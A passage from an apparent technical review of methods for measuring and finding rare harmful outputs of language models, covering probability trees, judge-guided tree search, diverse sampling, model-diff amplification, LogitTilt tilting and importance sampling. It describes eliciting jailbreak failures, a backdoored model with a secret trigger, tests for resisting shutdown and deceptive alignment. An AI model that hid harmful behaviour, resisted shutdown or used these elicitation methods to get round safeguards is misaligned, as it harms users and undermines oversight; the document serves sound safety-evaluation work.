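| Sure | Compliance | 0.08 × 0.50 | 0.040 | Harmful |
| Sure | Harmless answer | 0.08 × 0.45 | 0.036 | Safe |
| Sure | Discarded tokens | 0.08 × 0.05 | 0.004 | Unknown |
| Discarded tokens | Anything | 0.02 | 0.020 | Unknown |

The harmful mass is 0.049 and the unknown mass is 0.033, so the failure rate is between 4.9% and 8.2%. Greedy decoding would give a refusal and suggest a rate of zero.

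The lower limit is valid however the branches are chosen. As Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, the total probability of the harmful leaves in any part of the tree can't exceed the true failure rate. A poor choice of branches only makes the limit less useful. By contrast, the exact interval from a random sample has a lower limit of zero until the sample includes a failure, and even then the limit holds only at the stated confidence.

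A single wrong label can distort the estimate far more in a tree than in a random sample. If the judge mistook the refusal after "I" for compliance, the estimated probability of a harmful output would rise from 4.9% to 93.1%. Human reviewers should therefore check the labels, starting with the most probable leaves.

### Why the unknown mass matters

A program could instead rescale the kept probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. In the worked example, this would give a failure rate of 5.2%, with no sign that 3.3% of the probability was unexamined. The 5.2% would be right for a product that applied the same cut-offs when generating text, but not for the unrestricted model. Gross and colleagues decided against rescaling, to stay close to how the model generates text.

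If the kept tokens reach α at every step, the tree holds at least α^L of the probability, which is 98.01% for two steps at 0.99. The tree in the worked example holds only 96.7%, because the two-token limit (k = 2) stopped the program before it reached 0.99, both at the start and after "Sure". Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when k cuts a step short.

The number k alone gives no indication of how much is missing. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes the two extremes: one token might hold 99% of the probability, or every token in the vocabulary might be equally likely, in which case the top k hold almost none of it. The loss also compounds with depth:

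| Share held by the kept tokens at each step | Left in the tree after eight steps | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 83.2% |

The problem may be worst on the unlikely branches where failures often begin. Yang and colleagues found that inserting unexpected text into an answer can make the model's next tokens less predictable again, so the k most likely tokens would account for less of the probability on those branches.

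Gross and colleagues did not report the unknown mass for two of their LLMChecker results, though it could have been large in both. In one experiment, they measured the probability that different models would continue "The player won because" with male or female terms within five tokens, with α at 0.8 and k at 15. For Mistral-7B, they found 3.65% for male terms and 0.30% for female terms, and concluded that the model was biased towards men. But 0.8⁵ is only 0.33, so up to 67% of the probability could be unknown even if k never stopped a step before it reached α. That is easily enough to reverse the comparison. In another experiment, with α at 0.6 and a depth of ten, the tree was guaranteed to cover only 0.6% of the probability. They found a probability of 0.0000 that Llama 2 would keep a story above a readability threshold, which means little if the tree left out nearly everything.

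Keeping more of the probability can take a lot of computation. The Mistral tree had about 255,000 nodes and took more than six hours to build and about seven more to analyse. Gemma-7B needed only 94 nodes and seven seconds at the same settings, because its probabilities were much more concentrated. In a two-token test on the smaller Gemma-2B, reducing k from 32,000 to 9 shrank the tree from 9,637 nodes to 499 and lowered the result from 0.5% to 0.4%.

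An evaluator can also reduce the unknown mass by sampling from it. In the worked example, they could draw 100 answers that start down the discarded branches, choosing each branch in proportion to its probability. If none were failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate within those branches. The upper limit for the whole prompt would fall from 8.2% to 5.0%, but would now hold only at 95% confidence.

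### Four models with no greedy failures

Kapoor and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They set α to 0.99, k to 2 and L to 8, so each tree had at most 256 leaves. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models, also judged the leaves. Their program processes all the branches at each depth together, so it needs eight rounds of computation rather than one per node.

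None of the models failed on any request under greedy decoding, but their harmful mass differed about a hundredfold:

| Model | Failures under greedy decoding | Harmful mass | Rank correlation with sampled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.61 |

The last column gives correlations from a separate check. The researchers took 30 of the requests, reworded each in 18 ways meant to get around refusals, and drew 100 random answers to each of the 540 prompts. A different judge labelled these answers. Prompts with more harmful mass tended to fail more often when sampled (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for some requests and rewordings being more prone to failure than others.

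This is good evidence that harmful mass can help rank prompts, but not that it gives the right failure rate. If every harmful mass were ten times too high, the rank correlations would be the same. The check also used only reworded requests, so it doesn't directly support the figures for the plain ones.

The unknown mass makes some comparisons between models unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues define it but don't report it with these results. If the two-token limit, k, never cut a step short, the unknown mass would be at most 7.7%. Llama's failure rate would then be between 0.2% and 7.9%, and each Qwen model's between 0.4% and 8.1%, so the tree couldn't show which of them was safest. Mistral would clearly be the worst, with a rate of at least 21.1%. But k probably cut many steps short, because it allowed only two tokens at each. If the two most likely tokens held 90% of the probability at each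 step on average, more than half of the total probability would be unknown, and even Mistral's ranking would be uncertain.

Mistral's failures would also be easy to find without a tree. If a request has a failure rate of 21.1%, 15 randomly sampled answers have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. Only an evaluator who relies on greedy decoding would miss harmful mass of this size.

### Judging unfinished answers

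At a depth of eight tokens, the judge receives little more than the opening of an answer. For the fraudulent email, a leaf might read "Sure. Here is a draft that appears". The full answer could be a usable scam or a harmless training example. The model could also switch between compliance and refusal after the cutoff, as it could with any truncated answer.

Both limits on the failure rate depend on these labels. In the worked example, if 5% of the leaves labelled safe, weighted by probability, went on to become harmful, the true rate would be at least 9.5%, above the supposed maximum of 8.2%. If some of the leaves labelled harmful turned out to be harmless, the true rate could be below the supposed minimum of 4.9%.

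Nazeri and colleagues avoid the second problem by assuming that harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. This is reasonable if a failure means revealing a password, since later text can't undo the disclosure, but much less reasonable if the judge only predicts from "Sure" that a harmful answer will follow.

Judging openings may still be reasonable. Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so the opening should be a good guide to the rest. The correlations with complete sampled answers support this. But evaluators should count an opening that usually leads to harm as a probability of harm, not a certainty. *ProbGuard* (2026), which describes a system for stopping unsafe answers early, defines the risk of an unfinished answer as the probability that the complete answer will be unsafe. It estimates this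 by sampling several completions and taking the share that the judge labels unsafe. An evaluator could do the same for each leaf and multiply that share by the leaf's probability. The result would have some sampling error, but it would describe full answers.

### Expanding the most probable branch first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach, labeling only complete answers and counting everything unfinished as unknown. Its program always expands the most probable unfinished branch, rather than growing the tree one level at a time. It stops when no unfinished branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it runs out of budget. The researchers prove that no other order reaches a given tolerance with fewer *forward passes*, meaning runs of the model to compute the next token's probabilities.

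The program can label a branch a failure before the answer is complete if nothing later could undo the failure. In the paper's toy example, a model writes computer commands, and any answer containing a forbidden command is a failure. Labelling only complete answers places the failure rate between 9% and 42% after eight forward passes. Labelling a branch as soon as a forbidden command appears raises the lower limit to 17% and takes three fewer passes.

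Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 300 prompts per task, with system prompts designed to provoke failures. The ranges below are averages over the prompts, converted from the paper's probabilities of an acceptable answer.

| Model | Leaked a real email address (up to 16 tokens) | Wrote toxic text (up to 32 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% to 48.7% | 9.2% to 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 51.4% to 53.4% | 21.4% to 43.4% |
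| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7% to 53.0% | 60.6% to 99.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4% to 47.3% | 68.3% to 96.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7% to 49.0% | 76.3% to 97.8% |

The email ranges are narrow because the answers are short and a few addresses account for most of the probability. The ranges for toxic text are 21 to 39 points wide, but they have no sampling error and still separate the two Qwen3 models from the other three.

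The ranges can be much narrower when the product limits which tokens it samples. On a third task, writing insecure code, the average range for Qwen3-4B was 24.8 points wide at temperature 1 with no such limits. At temperature 0.7, with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20, the average range was 1.1 points wide, and computing it took about a quarter as many forward passes. The narrower range applies only to products that use those settings.

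Wadhwa and colleagues also compared their program with a random-sampling method. On toxic text, their program found 7.6 times as many prompts with a failure rate above 10%, using 4.4 times fewer forward passes. But the sampling method added up the probabilities of the distinct answers it drew instead of counting how many were failures. This is a very inefficient way to use a random sample, because most complete answers have tiny probabilities.

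Counting failures is a tougher comparison. The table shows the average width of the range for Qwen3-4B on the code task as the program continues. The last column gives the maximum width of an exact 95% interval if the evaluator used the same number of forward passes on random 32-token answers.

| Forward passes per prompt | Width of the tree's range | Random answers for the same cost | Widest exact 95% interval |
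|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | 39 points | 6 | 76 points |
| 1,161 | 25 points | 36 | 34 points |
| 6,126 | 15 points | 191 | 15 points |

The tree is more precise than random sampling on a small budget, and its limits are certain if the judge is right. Random sampling matches the tree's precision by about 6,000 forward passes and should be more precise after that, because a fivefold increase in budget cuts the width of the sampling interval by more than half but narrows the tree's range by only about 40%.

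### Long answers and rare failures

A bounded tree can go much deeper when most of the probability lies on a few paths. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how likely models were to reproduce 50-token passages from their training data, allowing for a few small changes. They used beam search, keeping about 20 partial answers at each step, and added up the probabilities of the close matches. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, this gave a lower limit of about 1%. That was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 random answers, and it took about as much computation as generating 20. The method worked because a model that has memorised a passage gives high probability to a few nearly identical texts.

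Most harmful answers and refusals can take many more forms. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two models that reason before they answer, and selected the cases where the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a request for toxic text. Nearly all the answers that followed were probably refusals, but the program could confirm that at least 90% of the probability was safe in only 45 of 103 cases for one model and 1 of 301 for the other. The refusals had so many possible wordings that most fell below the tolerance and stayed unknown.

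For a rare failure, the unknown mass can be far larger than the failure rate. In the earlier example, the model fails only when it opens with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", which happens once in 10,000 answers. With α at 0.99, the program keeps "Sorry" and discards "Sure" at the first step. The harmful mass is therefore zero, and the failure is counted in the unknown mass, along with everything the program discards later. Even if the unknown mass were 1%, the upper limit would be 100 times the true failure rate.

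## Searching for failures that random samples miss

An evaluator who doesn't need to account for all the probability in the tree can skip the likely refusals and search the branches where a failure seems more likely. A successful search produces a harmful answer for people to read, but no estimate of how often the model gives one. Some methods change which parts of the tree a program explores, and others change the model's token probabilities to make failures more likely. All the methods below need token probabilities or the model's weights.

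### A tree search guided by a judge

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri et al., 2026) describes BOA, a program that takes a model, a prompt, the sampling settings and a judge, and looks for a single answer that the judge labels a failure. It starts with random sampling, because some prompts fail so often that sampling is enough. If ten random answers include no failure, BOA searches the tree.

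BOA keeps a list of unfinished openings, each with a priority score. It takes the opening with the highest score, extends it with each token that the sampling settings allow, and scores the longer openings. To score an opening, it generates about ten trial continuations of up to 200 tokens. A judge model rates each one from 1 to 10 for how fully it complies with the request, and the opening's score is the average rating. If any continuation is a failure, BOA returns it and stops. BEAVER instead always expands the most probable opening, regardless of what it leads to.

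Plain sampling would make nearly all of the trial continuations refusals, so BOA chooses among the allowed tokens with equal probability for the first 20 tokens of an answer. It then samples from the model's own probabilities, which keeps the text coherent. A quick filter gives a very low score to answers with stock refusal phrases, so BOA doesn't have to run the judge model on them. BOA keeps the openings of these answers on the list because a model may refuse at first and comply later. This filter and other shortcuts, such as storing earlier ratings, let BOA judge about 9,700 answers per prompt instead of 990.

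### How probable an answer has to be

BOA ignores answers that the model would almost never write, so it needs a threshold for the probability of an answer. A fixed threshold would not work, because longer answers are less probable. Lin and colleagues adjust it for length:

threshold for n tokens = ε × the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled answer

For one token in the toy model, the average is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.08² + 0.02², or about 0.54, because the model picks a token with probability 0.7 on 70% of attempts, one with probability 0.2 on 20%, and so on. The evaluator chooses ε, which sets how much less probable than average an answer may be. Lin and colleagues mostly use one in 10,000, and they estimate the average from harmless prompts. Refusals are usually more predictable than helpful answers, so this probably makes the threshold more lenient than it would be if they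 used the harmful prompt itself.

The BOA paper describes an ε of one in 10,000 as covering failures that may appear once in 10,000 answers, but this is misleading. Suppose the first 50 tokens of a sampled answer have an average probability of one in a billion. With this ε, the threshold for a 50-token answer is one in ten trillion. BOA could therefore report a failure even if the model's only possible harmful answer appeared once in ten trillion answers.

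BOA can also make the opposite mistake, because it applies the threshold to each answer separately. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, spread evenly over a quadrillion different wordings. Each wording has a probability of one in 20 quadrillion, far below the threshold, so BOA would probably miss the failure. Even if its initial random sample included one of these answers, BOA would reject it as too improbable.

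### Found, not found and timed out

A search can end in three ways. If BOA finds a failure, the evaluator can read it and check the judge's label. If BOA explores every continuation above the threshold and finds no failure, it reports that none exists in that set. If it runs out of time first, the result is inconclusive.

Lin and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 128 harmful requests, using each model's default sampling settings and allowing ten minutes per request. For comparison, they ran plain sampling until it found a failure or had processed as many tokens as BOA. The table converts their percentages to numbers of requests.

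| Model | Requests with a failure found by plain sampling | Requests with a failure found by BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 117 | 122 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41 | 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 | 10 |

BOA did better on every model, but for six of the eight the difference was only three to five requests. Any one of those small differences could be due to chance, but BOA is unlikely to have done better on all eight models by chance. The results also depend heavily on the judge. In a preliminary test on Llama 2 7B, the discovery rate ranged from 35% with a simple word filter to 70% with the best judge model. Lin and colleagues chose the judge with the highest rate, but a judge could also get a higher rate by wrongly flagging more answers. Since BOA judges thousands of answers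 per prompt and stops at the first one flagged, people should read every failure it reports.

For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a failure on 31 requests, timed out on 89 and completed the search without finding a failure on eight. For the 70B version, the corresponding counts were 17, 53 and 58. The smaller model's search tree was much larger because it had more plausible tokens at each step, 2.33 on average compared with 1.77, and its refusals were about twice as long. The 70B model's lower discovery rate therefore does not result from a shorter search.

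Finding no failures in 3,000 random answers shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Lin and colleagues argue in their presentation slides that a finite sample can never establish safety, which is true if safety means that no harmful answer is possible. BOA can't give an upper limit on the failure rate, even when it completes the search, because it leaves out answers below its probability threshold, and their combined probability may be large. Lin and colleagues describe it as a tool for disproving safety rather than verifying it.

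### Changing the threshold or the settings

Lowering ε lets BOA search more of the tree. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found failures on 12.5% of requests when ε was 1, which requires a harmful answer to be at least as probable as the average. The share rose to 24.2% when ε was 10⁻⁴ and 31.3% when it was 10⁻⁸. Evaluators should therefore report ε and the time limit with any discovery rate.

The sampling settings mattered even more. With top-k at 5, 10 or 20, BOA found failures on more than 90% of requests to the same model. Unlike top-p, top-k keeps improbable tokens even when the model gives a refusal a high probability. Thirty requests produced a failure only under non-default settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have fitted the model too closely to its default settings. Looser settings could also have led to more failures simply by giving the search more branches to try.

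BOA also tested a model trained with *latent adversarial training*, which teaches a model to behave safely even when its internal calculations are disturbed. It found no failures under the default settings and only three with top-k at 5. This is encouraging, but finding no failures is stronger evidence if the searches finished than if they timed out.

BOA can also test prompts that an attacker has altered. On one set of altered prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, greedy decoding gave a harmful answer to 25% of the prompts, and BOA found one for 39%. On another set, for Qwen3 8B, the figures were 13% and 47%.

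### Keeping the answers that differ most

Reviewing a random sample is slow mainly because most refusals are so alike. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) introduced Progressive Diverse Population Sampling, which starts many short answers and repeatedly discards those that resemble others. It is based on the premise that harmful answers usually differ in meaning from refusals, so keeping a varied set should keep some harmful answers if there are any.

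To produce 16 finished answers, the program works in four stages:

| Stage | Answers in progress | Tokens added to each | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 256 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 16 |

After each of the first three stages, it chooses a set of answers that scores well on this measure:

average quality + λ × average distance between pairs of answers

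An answer's quality is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which penalises text to which the model assigns low probability. The program measures the distance between two answers by comparing the model's internal representations of them. λ sets how much variety counts towards the score. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so the program builds one by repeatedly adding the answer that raises the score most. Under certain conditions, the resulting set achieves at least half of the best possible score.

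The program doesn't use a judge to choose answers, so it can keep the kinds of harmful answers a judge would overlook. However, it may discard a harmful answer that closely resembles a refusal. Hajra and colleagues plotted 1,024 answers to each of several prompts and found that harmful ones mostly formed separate clusters, but they acknowledge that this may not be true for every model or prompt.

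### When only a few answers can be reviewed

Hajra and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 100 requests from each of four public test sets. The table gives the average share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

| Answers to review per request | Plain sampling | Progressive Diverse Population Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 97% | Not applicable |

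Reviewing 64 selected answers was about as effective as reviewing 1,024 random ones. Generating the 64 took 8% to 29% of the computing time needed for 1,024 complete answers. The reduction was largest for long answers, because the time spent starting 1,024 short ones matters less as the finished answers get longer.

The advantage over a small random sample holds only if reading is the bottleneck. With the stage sizes above, producing 16 selected answers takes 94,208 tokens, enough to generate 184 random answers of the same length. An evaluator with a good automatic judge could score all 184 and read the worst 16, which would be a tougher baseline than 16 random answers.

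These percentages may be unreliable. Hajra and colleagues sampled 1,024 random answers per request from Qwen2.5-7B and found a failure on at least 98% of requests in each test set. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request from the same model but found a failure on only 64% of requests. The two studies used different requests, but answers wrongly flagged as failures could also explain some of the gap.

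The method also works less well when failures are very rare. If none of the initial 1,024 openings leads to a failure, no selection rule can find one. On one test set, 64 selected answers from the larger Qwen3-32B revealed a failure on 43% of requests, compared with 56% for 1,024 random answers and 15% for 64 random answers.

### Exaggerating what training changed

A developer who has just trained a model often wants to know whether the training introduced a new problem. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to check. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, takes the raw token scores from before and after training and exaggerates the difference:

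amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

The program samples the next token from the amplified scores, recalculates both sets of scores with that token added, and repeats the amplification for each later token. Suppose the odds of a harmful first token were one in a million before training and one in 10,000 afterwards. Training multiplied the odds by 100, so an α of 1 multiplies them by 100 again, to one in 100.

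Goodfire tried this in three experiments:

| Model and test | Failures in plain sampling | Failures after amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad, then asked about an unrelated personal problem | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training run, asked for a hurtful remark | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model trained to repeat a hostile phrase after a secret trigger, given random prompts without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

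The OLMo result is the most useful to a developer. By the end of its training, the model complied with the request once in 100 attempts under plain sampling. Amplification therefore gave an early warning of a real change, but it overstated the eventual rate fourfold. Not every flagged answer was clearly harmful. In the first experiment, the judge flagged one that advised the user to build a friendship with a husband before leaving him.

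Amplification finds only failures that training made more likely. It does not boost a harmful answer whose token probabilities were the same before and after training. If safety training made a failure rarer without removing it, amplification would make it rarer still. The method is therefore better suited to finding side effects of training than failures that safety training did not remove. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses a similar amplification to check fine-tuned models for hidden behaviour.

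### Tilting a model towards a chosen behaviour

An evaluator who already knows which behaviour to look for can use LogitTilt, which compares the target model with itself and so doesn't need a second model. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds LogitTilt to Bloom, Anthropic's open-source testing tool.

In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. A language model uses the description to invent scenarios in which the behaviour might occur, then plays the user in conversations with the target. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result, the *elicitation rate*, is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The best judge model that Gupta and colleagues tried agreed well with human scores on 40 conversations (a correlation of 0.86). They recommend Petri for discovering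 problems and Bloom for measuring how widespread they are. But Bloom's scenarios are designed to bring out the behaviour, so the elicitation rate is not the rate at which ordinary users would encounter it. The elicitation rate also depends on which model plays the user.

LogitTilt changes how the target chooses its tokens in these conversations. At each step, the program calculates the target's token probabilities twice. One calculation uses the conversation as it stands, and the other adds hidden instructions to show the behaviour. The program then combines the two:

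tilted probability ∝ ordinary probability × (probability with the hidden instructions)^β

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to sum to one. A token scores highly if the target has some chance of producing it normally and is likely to produce it when made to misbehave. When β is 0, this is ordinary sampling. The table applies the formula to the toy model's first token, using invented probabilities for the second calculation.

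| First token | Ordinary probability | With hidden instructions | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Sure | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| First | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A strong tilt could push the target into text that it would never write on its own. The program therefore excludes any token that the target would ordinarily give a probability below one in 10,000. If no token qualifies, the program uses the target's most likely one. This floor applies to each token separately, so an answer with three tokens at one in 10,000 could still pass, even though their combined probability is one in a trillion. The search also misses any failure that requires a token below the floor.

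An alternative that may be simpler is to sample from the target with the hidden instructions alone. In the main test, this produced the behaviour almost as reliably as LogitTilt, but the answers were much less plausible for the ordinary model. The geometric mean of their token probabilities was 13%, compared with 37% for LogitTilt.

### How much tilting helped

Skapars and Manino tested four open-weight models with three to five billion parameters on eight behaviours, including political bias, dangerous medical advice and resisting shutdown. Each test used 100 scenarios with three messages from the simulated user. The baseline ran every scenario eight times with plain sampling and kept one high-scoring conversation for each. The other methods had about the same computing time.

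The one comparison reported in detail tested Qwen3.5-4B for encouraging self-harm. *Behaviour presence* is the judge's average score as a percentage.

| Method | Behaviour presence |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.0% |
| Revising the simulated user's strategy after each attempt | 66.2% |
| LogitTilt | 99.5% |
| LogitTilt with revised strategies (WILT) | 100.0% |

When a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same conversations, the baseline got 44.3% and LogitTilt 96.0%, so the advantage doesn't depend on the original judge.

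WILT beat the baseline in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. LogitTilt alone beat it in 25, tied in two and did worse in five, all five on Gemma-4-E4B. On that model, no method raised the score for encouraging self-harm above 50%. The researchers suggest that Gemma sometimes refused even with the hidden instructions, which would leave LogitTilt with little effect. A low score after tilting may therefore mean either that the model resists the behaviour or that the hidden instructions did not work.

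Tilting also changed which models looked safe. With the baseline, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on three behaviours, but with WILT both scored badly. Skapars and Manino assume that WILT is closer to the truth about worst-case behaviour because it finds more examples. That is reasonable for testing whether the evaluator can bring out the behaviour at all. For ordinary use, the gap found by the baseline may matter more, because users interact with the untilted model.

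### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

Behaviour presence is an average score, so a presence of 55% could mean that every conversation scored 5.5, or that half scored 10 and half scored 1. The average also comes from conversations that the program tilted and then selected. For both reasons, a presence of 99.5% does not mean that 99.5% of the target's answers are harmful.

Even the true share of failures among tilted answers would depend mostly on the search settings. The toy model's failure rate is 9% without tilting. If the program tilts only the first token, the share of failures rises to 35% with β at 1 and 63% with β at 2. The target hasn't changed, and an evaluator could get almost any percentage by adjusting β.

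Selecting varied answers has a similar effect. Suppose 24 of 1,024 openings lead to failures and the rest lead to refusals. A program that keeps 32 very different openings might choose 16 from each group. Half of the reviewed answers would then be failures, although the failure rate is about 2.3%. The next section explains how to recover the rate by reweighting the answers, which requires the program to record how likely the altered model was to produce each one.

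Skapars and Manino tested how well their scores tracked frequency. They compared one tilted reply per scenario with the highest-scoring of several plain replies, and increased the number of plain replies until the average scores matched. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this took between 11 and 898 plain replies. On Qwen3.5-4B, tilting raised the score for political bias by 48 points and the score for encouraging self-harm by 44, but matching those scores took 63 plain replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to how rare the behaviour is.

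An answer's average token probability doesn't show how often the model would give answers like it. LogitTilt's answers about self-harm had an average token probability of 54.4% under the ordinary model, slightly above the baseline's 51.1%. This suggests that the text is plausible word by word, but one very unlikely token barely changes the average. Suppose the first token of a 200-token answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and each of the others has a probability of 60%. The average is 59.7%, yet the model starts this way only once in 10,000 answers.

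The failure rate is the total probability of all harmful wordings, so even the full probability of one answer is not enough to determine it. Skapars and Manino found that the high-scoring replies plain sampling eventually produced differed from those LogitTilt had found.

### Whether an example or a probability is more useful

Skapars and Manino argue that a developer gains more from an example of a failure than from an estimate of its probability. An example can help the developer diagnose the cause, retrain the model or improve a monitor meant to catch the failure. Hajra and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They retrained a model to avoid harmful answers collected in three ways, then drew 64 random answers per request. Before retraining, 75% of requests produced at least one harmful answer. Training on failures from plain sampling reduced this to 36%, and training on the more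 varied failures from their own method reduced it to 24%.

Angell and colleagues argue for measuring the probability of a behaviour, since even very rare behaviour will occur when people query models billions of times a day. Finding one harmful answer doesn't show how rare such answers are, because any text is possible under unrestricted sampling.

A failed search is also weak evidence of safety. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without relying on finding inputs that cause it. ARC was particularly concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training to hide different aims. Such a model might fail only in situations that testers never think to create. In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal. Eric explains in *ARC progress update* that its researchers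 now want to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

Examples of failures are more useful to a developer repairing a model, but the failure rate matters more to someone deciding whether to release it, because one harmful answer could represent one failure in 100 or one in ten trillion. The evaluator can often estimate part of this rate from the example itself. Suppose BOA finds a harmful answer whose first eight tokens have a combined probability of 0.2%. The evaluator fixes those tokens, draws 100 new continuations from the unaltered target, and finds 40 failures. Failures with this opening then make up about 0.2% × 40%, or 0.08%, of all answers to the prompt. The full failure rate could be much higher, since other openings may also lead to harm.

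## Estimating a failure rate by importance sampling

Fixing an opening and drawing continuations from the target measures only the failures that begin that way. *Importance sampling* can cover all of a prompt's failures at once. The evaluator draws answers from a *proposal model*, an altered version of the target that fails more often, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration:

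weight = probability of the answer under the target ÷ probability of the answer under the proposal

estimated failure rate = total weight of the failures ÷ number of answers drawn

If the proposal is 50 times as likely as the target to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Answers that the judge passes add nothing to the failure total but still count towards the number of answers drawn.

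In the toy model, suppose the proposal is the same model with hidden instructions to misbehave, and the instructions change only the first token.

| First token | Target | Proposal | Weight | Share of these answers that fail | Failures among all proposal answers | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| I | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 5% | 0.75% | 1% |
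| Sure | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 75% | 45% | 6% |
| First | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% | 20% | 2% |

About 66% of the proposal's answers are failures, but weighting them gives an estimate of 9%, the target's true rate. Plain sampling would need 5.4 times as many answers for the same precision. Most of the remaining error comes from failures that open with "I". They make up only a ninth of the target's failures, but the proposal produces "I" as the first word less often than the target does, so each one has a large weight.

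### What the proposal has to be able to produce

The correction works for every failing answer separately. If the target writes the answer y with probability P(y) and the proposal writes it with probability Q(y), then y adds, on average,

Q(y) × P(y) ÷ Q(y) = P(y)

Summing this over all failing answers gives the failure rate, so the estimate is unbiased for any number of samples. The only condition is that the proposal can produce every failure the target can. If Q(y) is zero for one of those failures, the estimate omits it no matter how many samples the evaluator draws.

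An evaluator can easily break this condition by accident. A proposal that samples with top-p or top-k can't produce some answers that an unrestricted target can. LogitTilt's floor on token probabilities causes the same problem. The evaluator must also calculate P(y) under the real product's sampling settings and keep every answer drawn. Saving only the highest-scoring conversation from each scenario, as some search methods do, makes the weights wrong because they no longer match the chance that an answer ends up in the sample.

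The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the target. Every answer would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so a single answer would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the failure rate, so the practical aim is a model that makes all failures more likely by about the same factor.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two ways a real proposal falls short. For n answers from a proposal that fails with probability r,

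(relative error)² = [(1 − r) ÷ r + D ÷ r] ÷ n

The first term is large when the proposal rarely fails. In the second term, D measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the target's, using the chi-square divergence between the two. Raising r can make the estimate worse if it also makes D much larger.

### A failure that the proposal rarely produces

Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 answers, and the proposal fails half the time and raises the probability of every failure by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 answers sampled from the proposal, about 250 will be failures, and the estimate will have a relative error of about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about five million answers to reach the same relative error, and 500 plain samples would contain no failures 95% of the time.

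Now suppose the target also produces a second type of failure, on average once in 10,000 answers, but the proposal produces it only once in 100,000. The true failure rate is then two in 10,000. In 99.5% of runs, the 500 answers include no failure of the second type, and the estimate is still about one in 10,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, one appears with a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.00001, or 10. That one answer adds 10 ÷ 500, or 0.02, to the estimate, raising it to about 2%, a hundred times the true rate.

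The estimate is still unbiased, since a 0.5% chance of adding 0.02 contributes the missing one in 10,000 on average. But an evaluator who makes a single run will almost certainly get a wrong estimate. Plain sampling would be better here, because its variance for the same number of answers is a fifth of this proposal's, even though half of the proposal's answers are failures.

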